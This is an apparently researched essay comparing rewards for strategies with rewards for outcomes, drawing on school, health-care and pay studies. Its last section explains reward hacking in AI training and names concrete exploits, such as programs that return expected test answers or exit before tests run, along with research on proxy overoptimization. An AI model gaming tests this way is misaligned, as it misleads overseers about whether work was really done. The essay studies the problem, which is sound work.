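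These problems are hard because the total reward can stay flat for almost every choice and rise only near the best one, as with the sparse rewards of a beginner who never succeeds. They have just two steps, and the agent knows in advance how its actions lead from one situation to the next. The difficulty therefore can't come from luck or a long chain of steps, and counting the steps would not have predicted it.

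### How much the choice affects the reward

Russo analysed *success conditioning*, a simpler way of learning from results. A trainer collects a system's attempts, keeps the successful ones, and trains the system to imitate them. Engineers use versions of this to train language models, for instance on correct solutions the models produced themselves.

Russo found an exact formula for how much imitation helps in each situation. It takes the chance of eventual success after each possible action, divides the standard deviation of these chances by their mean, and squares the result. Russo calls this the *action-influence*, and it equals both the relative improvement from imitation and the size of the change in behaviour, measured in a standard way.

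The program that gets up early half the time has a 0.3 chance of success after an early start and a 0.1 chance otherwise. The mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the action-influence is 0.25. Success is three times as likely after an early start, so three-quarters of the program's successes follow early starts. If it imitates them, it gets up early three-quarters of the time, and its success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.25, a 25% improvement. For the charm, the action-influence is zero, so imitation changes nothing.

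Russo's example has two options that succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. Imitating successes raises the overall success rate from 0.5 to only 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. Neither distance nor a lack of data causes this dilution, since there is only one step and the calculation assumes an unlimited number of attempts. A trainer who compared the two options directly would find the better one, but by the earlier rule, the difference would reach twice its standard deviation only after about 20,000 tries of each.

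The result that bears most directly on the choice of a measure concerns proxies. If the trainer selects attempts by a proxy instead of real success, the gain on the real goal changes by this factor:

√(influence on the proxy / influence on the goal) × alignment

Alignment is the correlation between how much each action helps the proxy and how much it helps the goal. Suppose actions have four times as much influence on the proxy as on the goal, by Russo's measure. The square root of 4, multiplied by the alignment, gives the improvement from training on the proxy as a multiple of the improvement from training on the goal. That multiple is 1.2 when the alignment is 0.6 and 0.8 when it is 0.4. If the alignment is negative, training on the proxy does harm, and the harm grows with the influence.

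A measure close to the agent's choice usually has more influence and often less alignment, so by the formula, the commenter's preference for close measures is right in some cases and wrong in others. The pay formula for people leads to much the same conclusion, but this one applies to an agent that does not know what earned the reward. It covers only one round of imitation with exact data, so it leaves out the difficulty of learning from few attempts.

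Russo illustrates both factors with a hundred options, which we can think of as valleys. Ninety-nine have an average yield of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their yields swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1. The other reliably yields about 0.9. Suppose the tribe counts a day as a success only if the yield passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable valley passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitating successes quickly leads hunters to the best valley. At 0.99, the reliable valley passes about 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%. The tribe then trains its hunters to avoid the best valley, because near-perfect days are more common in the volatile ones.

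### Judges who reward luck

A reward for strategy avoids this noise only if the judge can ignore the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this in five studies with undergraduates. The students read about medical decisions or gambles for money and how each turned out. In one case, a doctor recommended a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain but killed 8% of those who had it, and the patient either recovered or died. Students rated the thinking behind the same decision as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was good.

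Judging a decision by its result can be sensible when the result adds information about the decision. The tribe that saw only the bags was right to think that an empty one made idling more likely. But Baron and Hershey's students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the result. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023) repeated it online with 692 and found the same bias.

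A manager who reviews decisions and tries to disregard how they turned out may therefore still reward luck. The reward is nominally only one step from the choice, but it carries some of the noise from all the steps between the choice and the result. Reviewing decisions before their results are known would avoid this, but it rules out learning from the results.

Large companies also seem to pay their chief executives for luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, isolated changes in a company's performance that its chief executive couldn't have caused. One of their three measures of luck was the world price of oil, which raises and lowers oil companies' profits. They found that pay rose as much for a dollar that came from luck as for a dollar of performance in general.

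In the standard theory, paying executives for luck is a mistake because they can't respond to a reward for something beyond their control. Bertrand and Mullainathan write that such pay adds risk without improving incentives. But it doesn't necessarily weaken them. An executive who earns the same extra pay for a dollar gained through skill as for a dollar gained through luck still has the same reason to exercise skill, and the company bears the cost of the added risk.

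Bertrand and Mullainathan thought that some executives had gained control over their own pay and used good years as an excuse to take more. They found that better-governed companies paid less for luck, which supports this view. Raith's model of specific knowledge suggests another explanation, which fits Holmström's warning about oil companies. Executives may know better than the owners how to respond to the price of oil, and pay that ignored the price would give them less reason to use that knowledge. This may explain some of the pay for luck, but it doesn't readily explain why better-governed companies pay less for it, unless their executives also have less use for such knowledge.

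### What would settle the question

In most of this evidence, several things change at once. A delayed reward leaves time for other behaviour, a longer causal chain usually gives luck more effect on the result, and a distant measure may be a better or worse guide to the goal. To test the commenter's claim, an experiment would have to add causal links between the action and the reward while holding everything else constant.

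In an experiment, people could choose repeatedly between two actions, one of which earns more on average. The difference in average earnings would be the same in every version of the task. In the first version, the action would lead straight to the payment. In the second, it would set off five further steps that never fail, but the wait for payment would be as long as in the first. In the third, the action would again lead straight to the payment, but the amount would vary at random as much as it would after five unreliable steps. The researchers would tell half the participants the odds and let the rest learn them. They would also give everyone a button that does nothing, to see how often people come to rely on it.

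If people who know the odds choose the better action less often when five reliable steps separate it from the reward, then causal links alone weaken a reward, and the commenter was right. If the reward weakens only when payments are random, the cause is noise, and a principal should worry about luck instead of distance. If it weakens only for people who have to learn the odds, that would suggest a problem with credit assignment, and explaining what earned the reward might work as well as moving the reward closer to the choice.

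Engineers could run the same comparison on AI systems at a much larger scale, with chains of 5, 20 and 100 steps and different amounts of randomness at each step. Emadi's model predicts no loss, however long the chain, when each step leads to a distinct next one, and exponential loss when the steps mix good and bad work together.

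## What experiments that pay people for effort or for results have found

Researchers have run large trials in schools and clinics in which they paid people either for doing particular work or for what the work achieved. These trials are less controlled than the experiment just described, because a school can't hold luck and delay constant while it changes how it pays. But they involve real money and real work, and they provide evidence on two claims that the three positions disagree about. Defenders of outcome rewards assume that people know, or can find out, how to get the result, and Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will lose its link to the target once people are paid according to it.

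Telling dilution from misdirection requires two results from each trial, one for what earned the money and one for what the payer wanted. Most of the school results are in standard deviations of test scores. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

### Paying pupils for books, tests and grades

Between 2007 and 2009 the economist Roland Fryer ran experiments in struggling schools in three American cities. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports on about 27,000 pupils in 203 schools, roughly half of which were randomly chosen to offer payments. In each city he also looked at a separate test that pupils were not paid for, which serves here as the target.

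| Pupils | What earned money | Average earnings | Effect on what earned money | Effect on unpaid reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, second grade | $2 for each book, after passing a quiz on it | $14 | Unknown, as nobody counted books in the other schools | +0.012 |
| New York, fourth grade | Up to $25 for each of ten tests | $139 | Slightly negative | −0.026 |
| New York, seventh grade | Up to $50 for each of ten tests | $232 | −0.053 in English, −0.115 in maths | +0.004 |
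| Chicago, ninth grade | Up to $50 per course every five weeks, depending on the grade | $696 | +0.093 in average grade | −0.006 |

None of the effects in the last column differs reliably from zero, and neither do the effects on mathematics. Fryer's experiments were large enough to detect gains of about 0.15 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller ones. He pointed out that even a small gain might be worth the money, since the schemes cost little.

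The New York result is a problem for anyone who wants to reward results. The pupils liked the scheme. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously for paid tests every day. In a short quiz, 90% of pupils understood the basic rules. Yet the paid pupils scored, if anything, lower than pupils who took the same tests without pay. Goodhart's law can't explain this, because it concerns cases where the measure rises without the target, and here the measure didn't rise.

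Fryer had seven full-time researchers follow twelve of the New York pupils and their families and observe ten classrooms. After each test, the researchers asked the pupils how they could earn more next time, and all twelve found the question hard. The pupils suggested reading the questions more carefully, not rushing, or checking that they had entered their answers correctly. Nobody mentioned doing homework, reading the textbook or asking a teacher about a confusing topic, though one girl said it would be nice to have a tutor. Twelve pupils are a small sample, but their answers fit the test scores well.

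Second graders in Dallas were paid $2 for reading a book and passing a quiz on it. They could earn the money without knowing how to raise a test score or what reading would do for them. This looks like the best case for rewarding a strategy, in which the person paying knows what works and the person being paid doesn't.

But the overall result in Dallas was hardly better than in New York. The effects on reading in Dallas and among New York fourth graders differ by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the standard error of that difference (the typical size of an error due to chance) is about 0.08. The case for paying pupils to read books therefore depends on Fryer's separate results for two groups in Dallas. Pupils who took the reading test in English gained 0.173 standard deviations, while those in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, lost 0.118. The gain is 2.5 times its standard error,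 but the loss is only slightly larger than its standard error. Fryer also divided the pupils in several other ways, which raises the chance of finding a striking difference by luck, but he reported that standard corrections for this did not change his conclusions.

The Spanish result, if it is real, is more interesting for this debate. Pupils in the bilingual classes read about 15 books each, 6 of them in English, compared with 10 in regular classes. Fryer suspected that reading in English had interfered with the formal Spanish they were learning at school. The loss came entirely from the weakest pupils, whose schools were giving them the most intensive Spanish teaching. He said that settling the matter would take another experiment, with pay for books in Spanish. If he is right, the experiment paid pupils to follow strategies that suited some of them and not others.

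### Four explanations for the same results

In a working paper with the same title, Fryer (2010) claimed that paying pupils for inputs raises achievement but paying them for output does not. He dropped that claim from the published version, where he called the comparison between cities speculative and listed four explanations, the first of which was that pupils do not know how to learn.

The second is a lack of self-control. Pupils may know that homework helps but fail to do it every evening for the sake of a test five weeks away. Pupils reading books in Dallas got quicker encouragement, but only from their quiz results, since the cheques arrived just three times a year.

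The third is that effort may need help from other people. A pupil can read a book alone, but studying harder for a mathematics test may be useless without a good teacher. Fryer tested this in New York by dividing pupils by how much their teachers usually raised scores. In fourth-grade mathematics the payments seemed to work better with the more effective teachers, with an effect of 0.135 against 0.046 for the less effective ones, but in seventh grade the pattern was reversed.

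The last explanation is that luck weakens the link between a pupil's work and the reward. Fryer ranked the three schemes by how much luck affected payment, with books the least affected, then grades, then tests. The effects shrank in the same order. This is limited evidence, because three schemes would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Luck also shouldn't have deterred pupils who knew that reading and homework raise the expected score and who didn't much mind risk. If pupils can't tell that their own work matters at all, this explanation becomes the same as the first.

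The amount of money probably doesn't explain the results. Fryer estimated that a pupil whose score rose by 0.25 standard deviations would earn about $14 in Dallas and in fourth grade in New York, but over $30 among the older pupils in New York and Chicago.

Fryer and Holden (2012), in *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives*, modelled the explanation from ignorance, with a principal who knows how actions lead to results and an agent who doesn't but can learn by experimenting. This is the reverse of specific knowledge, where the agent knows and the principal doesn't. They tested the model in fifty Houston schools by paying pupils, parents and teachers for specific inputs. They wrote that the evidence fitted the model's main predictions but that other explanations were possible. Paying the adults as well makes it harder to choose between the explanations, because a pupil who does better may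 have needed either instructions or help.

### Midwifery by the rules or by results

The Dallas and New York experiments differed in the pupils' age and the kind of work as well as the city. A trial of maternity care in India, reported in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, kept the work the same. Miller, Donato and colleagues offered some providers a contract that rewarded inputs (what they did for their patients) and others one that rewarded outputs (how the patients fared). The researchers observed and verified both inputs and outputs.

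The two contracts reduced severe bleeding after childbirth by similar amounts, but the payments for outputs were four times as large. That is a strong reason for a health ministry with a fixed budget to pay for inputs. Paying for outputs wasn't necessarily four times as wasteful, though, since the extra money went to the providers and wasn't lost. We also can't tell from this comparison what an output contract would have achieved at a quarter of the price. It may well have achieved less if providers dislike risk.

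In the same trial, providers did equally well under the input contract whatever their qualifications, but under the output contract those with advanced qualifications may have done better than the rest. The paper hedges this second finding, which an earlier version stated outright, so it is best treated as tentative.

If this finding holds up, it supports rewarding strategies for less qualified providers and rewarding outcomes for highly qualified ones. A list of approved steps gave less qualified providers knowledge they might otherwise have lacked, but it left highly qualified providers no room to use what they knew beyond the list. However, the researchers could randomly assign only the contracts, not the providers' qualifications. Better-qualified providers may also have had better equipment or healthier patients, and either could have made it easier to do well under an output contract.

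### When the strategy is to turn up

In some jobs the first step is undisputed. Teachers, for example, have to show up before any teaching method can work. Teachers at informal schools in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan were often absent. A trial there between 2003 and 2006 used cameras to monitor their attendance every day and tied their salaries to the number of days they came.

Duflo and Hanna (2005), in *Monitoring Works*, used unannounced visits to all the schools and found that teachers were absent 42% of the time in the comparison schools and 22% in the schools with cameras. After a year, children in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests and were 40% more likely to get into regular schools.

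More days at school meant more days of teaching, although a teacher could have come in for the photograph and then done nothing. During visits to open schools, teachers were as likely to be teaching as in the comparison schools, and about as many children were there. Teacher attendance was 78% instead of 58%, or about a third higher, which is close to the 30% extra instruction reported in *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action.

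Each extra day of attendance added roughly an ordinary day's teaching, and how much teaching that is depends on what teachers normally do once they arrive. Another group of economists found that teachers in rural Kenya were absent from school 20% of the time but absent from class 27% of the time. Some were drinking tea in the staff room during lessons. Paying teachers there for attendance recorded by a camera at the school gate might have partly rewarded extra time in the staff room.

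The Indian trial introduced the cameras and the new pay together, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being paid. To separate them, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, modelled teachers' decisions about whether to work. Pay didn't rise in a straight line with attendance, so an extra day could be worth more or less depending on how many days the teacher had already worked. The researchers concluded that teachers responded strongly to the money. No teachers in the trial were paid for test scores, so it doesn't show whether that would have worked better or worse.

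### Kenyan teachers and the exam

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a scheme in Kenya that rewarded teachers for results. From 1998, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools if their pupils did well in the district's exams. A lottery picked the 50 from a list of 100, and the other 50 served as a comparison group. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. The study followed the results for the two years of the scheme and the year after.

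The charity had anticipated some tricks. It counted only pupils who had enrolled before the scheme began, so schools couldn't recruit clever ones for the exam. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away, it gave absent pupils very low marks, such as 15 for a multiple-choice paper on which random guessing would probably score 25. A school could therefore gain ten marks by getting a pupil who had learned nothing to take the exam and guess.

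The schools' scores on the prize formula rose substantially, and Glewwe and colleagues calculated that about two-thirds of the rise came from more pupils taking the exams. Exam marks rose too, but the dropout rate, which the charity had hoped to reduce, stayed the same. The charity also gave pupils a separate exam that didn't count towards the prizes, and the gains on it were small and could have been due to chance. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones, which suggests that some of what they had learned was how to guess.

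The teachers' behaviour fits this account. They attended no more often than before and set no more homework. What they did more of was extra sessions to prepare for the exam. Innovations for Poverty Action, in *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya*, puts the increase at 4.2 percentage points in the first year and 7.4 in the second. (Three-quarters of the teachers in a survey said they were setting more homework because of the prizes, but the pupils reported no difference. Anyone who wants to reward strategies on the basis of what people say about them should bear this in mind.)

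The response grew in the second year, which looks like drift. Glewwe and colleagues wrote that teachers had by then had time to learn how the scheme worked. In a simple analysis of their data, preparation sessions were associated with much higher exam scores than regular attendance was, so the teachers had chosen an efficient way to raise the measure.

They seem to have known how to raise the measure, which the New York pupils didn't. People who have no idea how to raise a measure can't exploit it, so the reward is wasted, but people who know an easy way will use it whether or not it serves the goal. Defenders of outcome rewards are right that people's knowledge makes such rewards more powerful, but it makes them more powerful at encouraging bad methods as well as good ones.

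The Kenyan trial is good evidence that a rewarded measure can improve without a matching improvement in its target, but not that the target suffers. The results on broader learning were close to zero or slightly positive, so the sessions don't seem to have displaced much ordinary teaching. Pupils may also have made some real gains that the separate exam missed, because it was easier than the district's and used a different format in the second year. However, the gains on the prize formula disappeared once the prizes stopped.

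Whether the scheme wasted the charity's money also depends on whose goal we consider. Exam results decide which secondary school a child gets into, so a family may be very glad of a teacher who drills its child in exam technique. But if drilling only moves one child ahead of another for a school place, society gains nothing from it.

The prizes went to whole schools, which should have weakened the incentive for each teacher, as with the hunters who shared a monthly bonus. But a typical school had twelve teachers, six of them in the relevant grades, and they could see whether their colleagues turned up. The group may have been small enough for the shared reward to work.

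### Testing whether a measure has come loose

The charity could see the gap in Kenya because it had paid for a second exam. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004) devised the more general test mentioned earlier, which compares a measure with the goal before and after rewards begin. They count a fall in the correlation between the two as evidence of gaming.

Suppose the tribe weighs all the food each hunter brings home and also counts her rabbits. Before any reward, the count reflects her food plus luck. If each has a variance of 1, the correlation between count and food is 1/√2, or 0.71. Once the tribe rewards rabbits, some hunters dig out many litters and others few. If these useless additions to the count have a variance of 2 and are unrelated to how much food a hunter brings, the count's total variance rises to 4 and the correlation drops to 1/√4, or 0.5.

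The test misses gaming that everyone does to the same extent, which might be the worst kind. If every hunter adds exactly ten young rabbits to her count, the correlation stays at 0.71, because adding the same number to every count doesn't change how the hunters compare. The test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose nobody digs out litters, and the reward works so well that idle hunters catch up with diligent ones. If the variance of food falls from 1 to 0.25 and luck stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.45, lower than in the example with gaming.

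Courty and Marschke applied the test to a public-sector organisation and found evidence consistent with gaming. The published version, *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, refers more broadly to a change in association and reaches a similar conclusion. This supports Goodhart's law in an ordinary workplace, but there was no random assignment, so something else may have changed at the same time as the rewards. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* applies the test to economic value added, a measure of company profit after the cost of capital, and addresses that problem with a difference-in-differences comparison. This subtracts the change without the new measure from the change with it, which removes shocks that affect both groups equally, such as a recession.

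A weaker correlation doesn't show how much damage the gaming does, because staff who merely choose a flattering way to fill in a form may make the measure worse without making their work worse. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied a large government organisation whose staff had some choice in how they reported results, and found that strategic reporting did have a negative effect on the organisation's true goal. The Kenyan teachers had spent extra hours on preparation without much sign of neglecting other work, so gaming can do much less harm in some places than in others.

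### Having to explain a decision or answer for the result

Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on a milder incentive, having to justify oneself to somebody. Under process accountability, people expect others to judge how they made a decision, rather than how well it turned out, as under outcome accountability.

Early results favoured judging people on their process. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw studied people who had made an investment that went badly and had to decide how much more to put in. Those who expected to be judged on how they made the decision put less additional money into the failing option than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. Someone judged on the outcome will look foolish if the investment fails, and so has a reason to keep it going in the hope that it recovers.

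In 2011, Bart de Langhe and colleagues found a limit to this. They asked people to predict a quantity from several clues. Process accountability led to better predictions than outcome accountability when each clue added something to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. The researchers argued that having to explain yourself encourages you to look for a rule you can state, which helps only if such a rule fits the task. People can also judge by recalling similar cases, and having to explain themselves didn't improve that. This is close to the point about specific knowledge, since it is hard to reward people for how they reach a judgement when they can't put it into words.

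In a forecasting tournament that Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2017, more than a thousand people predicted world events over many months. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy (outcome accountability), their reasoning (process accountability), or both. The outcome group made more accurate forecasts than the process group, and the gap widened over time, but the process group was better at passing on useful knowledge to others. People who answered for both made more accurate forecasts than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

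The tournament suited outcome rewards unusually well. Accuracy was almost exactly what the organisers wanted, so distortion was small, and forecasters answered many questions, which averages out luck. World events also change so quickly that a fixed list of good methods would go out of date. In Simonson and Staw's experiment, people faced a single decision after a loss, and the wish to avoid blame for it led them to decide worse. The two findings are compatible, but neither study paid people for performance, so little can be learned from them about how large a reward should be.

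### Comparisons that are fair and ones that are not

In most of the comparisons, something besides the kind of reward also changes, so counting how often each kind did better would not reliably show which works better.

| Comparison | What is the same | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or outputs in Indian maternity care | The work and the trial | Payments for outputs were four times as large |
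| Books in Dallas or tests in New York | Both paid pupils for a year | City, age, unpaid test, earnings and difficulty of the work |
| Attendance in India or exam scores in Kenya | Both rewarded teachers | Country, rate of absence, salaries or prizes, individual or shared rewards |
| Prize exams or separate exams in Kenya | The pupils and their teachers | Difficulty and, in the second year, the type of question |
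| Process or outcome accountability in forecasting | The questions and the period | Little, but nobody's pay depended on it |

The maternity trial is the fairest comparison of paying for inputs with paying for outputs. Both benefited patients about equally, but their costs were very different. In the school trials, paying Indian teachers for attendance raised learning, while paying Kenyan teachers for exam results mostly raised exam results. This doesn't show that rewarding strategies is better for teachers in general, because India's teachers were absent about twice as often as Kenya's to begin with, so there was more to gain from getting them into the classroom.

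A better trial could start from the New York scheme, where it is unclear why the reward had no effect. Every group of schools would offer the same average payment, to avoid the difficulty with the maternity trial. The first group would pay for test scores as before. The second would do the same, but also tell pupils which kinds of study raise scores. If the payments then worked, the best explanation for the earlier failure would be that pupils hadn't known how to improve. The third would split the tests into short daily ones and pay pupils the next day, which Fryer suggested as a way to check whether a lack of self-control was the reason. He argued that it couldn't be if pupils still didn't improve.

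A fourth group would get a tutor. A fifth would be paid according to the average score on several versions of each test, to reduce the role of luck without changing what the pupils had to learn. Tutoring and study advice can raise scores by themselves, so each would need a matching group that got the help without the payments. A last group would earn money for studying, whatever their scores. It would be sensible to pay for several activities, so that pupils didn't drop everything except the one that paid. Fryer, Devi and Holden (2012) did this with pupils in Washington DC in *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*.

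All the groups would also take an unpaid exam in a different format, to check whether any gains were real. The trial would have to run for at least two years, because the Kenyan teachers took that long to work out the scheme. It would also need many more schools than Fryer's experiments, which had between 40 and 121 in each city and could reliably detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The difference between two partly successful schemes would often be half that or less, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many schools.

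## How training an AI system on outcomes reinforces unintended behaviour

When an AI system is trained on outcomes, the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, whether the score came from the method the engineers intended, from luck or from an exploit. The system doesn't need to work out what will raise its score, whereas the teachers in Kenya had to work out that exam practice would win them prizes.

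Suppose engineers reward a system for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The system earns the same reward for a correct program as for a faulty one whose errors the tests don't reveal, or one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Some testing software also counts a program as passing if it exits before any test runs, so that program would earn the same reward too.

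With the policy-gradient method, random pushes towards or away from a useless habit, such as wearing a lucky charm, cancel out over many attempts. The pushes towards an exploit add up because it raises the score. More training therefore tends to remove useless habits but strengthen exploits.

For example, suppose a system uses an exploit in 2% of its attempts, and the exploit always passes the tests. In the other 98%, it tries to solve the problem, and 20% of those attempts pass. The engineers keep the attempts that pass, train the system to imitate them, and repeat the process. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the system doesn't get better at solving the problem.

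| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass the tests | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 22% | 20% |
| 1 | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| 2 | 34% | 47% | 13% |
| 3 | 72% | 77% | 6% |
| 4 | 93% | 94% | 1% |

At the start, passing the tests was good evidence of a real solution, since about 91% of the attempts that passed were honest. After four rounds, fewer than 2% were. The system's behaviour changed while the tests stayed the same, so this is the kind of drift that happens when agents find new ways to raise the measure.

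The odds of using the exploit grow fivefold each round because it passes five times as often as an honest attempt. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the odds would grow by only 11% a round. Exploits therefore spread fastest on hard problems. But if the system never tried the exploit, training couldn't strengthen it, and the tests might look sound for years.

### Proxies that can be hacked

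Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe from this problem. They call a proxy hackable if a system could change its behaviour in a way that raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, even if training would never lead to that change.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner assigns a value to each clean room but rewards the robot according to a simpler list.

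| Value of a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen | Reward for each | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Ignoring the kitchen creates ties but never reverses a ranking |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone earns more than the other two rooms together, but is worth half as much |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen, but are worth less |

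Leaving out a room or rounding off the values is sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when without working through the combinations.

Even the two safe proxies are safe only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room on some days and not others, and the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic and bedroom. If it cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, it earns 0.6 a day and its work is worth 0.6 a day to the owner. If it cleans the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day, it earns only 0.5 a day, although its work is worth 1.5.

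Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can mix its actions in any proportion, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every behaviour the same score. This holds even among only the behaviours that score well on the proxy. But if the system has a finite list of behaviours, at least one useful unhackable proxy always exists.

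The theorem shows only that some behaviours are ranked wrongly. Training might never reach those behaviours, or they might differ very little in value. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was strict, and left open whether a hackable proxy could be safe if engineers optimised it only a little.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explained what happens as training on an imperfect proxy continues. They represent each behaviour as a point in space, determined by how often it takes each action in each situation. Together, the possible behaviours form a solid shape with flat faces and sharp corners. They represent a reward as an arrow through this shape, pointing in the direction in which the reward rises fastest.

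The angle between two such arrows shows how much the rewards differ, much as the angle in the pay model measures distortion. At 0° both rewards rank all behaviours the same way. (The calculation ignores differences between the rewards that no change in behaviour could affect.)

Suppose a program controls a simulated hunter, who can spend each day snaring grown rabbits, digging out litters or idling. A day of snaring provides one unit of food and the other activities provide none. At first the program chooses at random, so the hunter spends a third of the days on each. The possible mixes of the three activities form a triangle, with one corner for each activity, and the program starts in the middle. Training moves it in the direction that raises the rabbit count fastest.

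| | Litters count for more | Grown rabbits count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits counted for a day of snaring | 2 | 3 |
| Rabbits counted for a day of digging | 3 | 2 |
| Angle between count and food | 79° | 41° |
| Food per day at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Food per day once the hunter never idles | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Food per day at the highest count | 0 | 1 |

In both versions, the program first raises the count mainly by cutting idle days, and the hunter also brings home more food. Once no idle days are left, the program has reached the edge of the triangle and can raise the count further only by replacing one kind of hunting with the other. If litters count for more, it stops snaring and the food runs out.

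If the angle is less than 90° and training starts away from the edges, the true reward always rises at first. Whenever training runs into an edge, it has to change direction, and the true reward may then start to fall. A larger angle or more training makes a fall more likely.

Unlike in the simplest pay model, the hunter's tasks here compete for her time, so a day she spends on litters leaves one less day for food.

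Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly chosen rewards and proxies at various angles to those rewards. They collected 30,400 data points, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The percentage depends on how they chose the worlds and the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens with language models.

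They also devised a rule for when to stop. Suppose the engineers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They should stop when the proxy's rise per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times what it would be if no edges were in the way. At that point, at least one true reward that fits what the engineers know would start to fall.

In the rabbit example, the rate drops to about a third of its original value at the edge of the triangle. The sine of 79° is 0.98 and the sine of 41° is 0.65, so the rule stops training at the edge in both versions. Stopping there saves 0.40 units of food in the version where litters count for more. In the other version it gives up 0.40 units, because the food would have risen to 1 if training had continued. The rule can't avoid this loss, because litters could also be the more nourishing catch when the angle is 41°.

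In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It also gives no guarantee if the engineers underestimate the angle. To estimate the angle, they need some way to check the true reward occasionally, such as expert judgement. This is like the tribe weighing a few hunters' food to find out how closely its rabbit count tracks the amount of food.

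### Pushing a learned score too far

Language models show the same rise and fall when engineers train them on scores from a *reward model*, an AI model that learns from examples to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI did the early work on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the "gold model", in place of people. They then trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices.

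They then raised the proxy score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, and simple formulas fitted the curves well:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

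Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the model's original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α describes the early gain, and β how quickly it turns into a loss. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so engineers could optimise against them further before the gold score fell.

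Noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. When researchers select answers by their proxy score, half of any gain in that score comes from the gold score and half from noise. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

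Gao and colleagues thought the fall came mainly from answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the examples it learned from, a proxy may score longer answers higher without limit. It then ranks ordinary answers correctly and goes wrong only when training the AI system produces answers much longer than those examples.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might break down once systems could do so. Later work has mostly found the same problem with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results,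 and correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

Better proxies help, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000, and found that the highest gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that relationship were proportional, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the last. It also reports that judges that reason before giving a score do better on validation tests, but often lose this advantage once a system trains against them.

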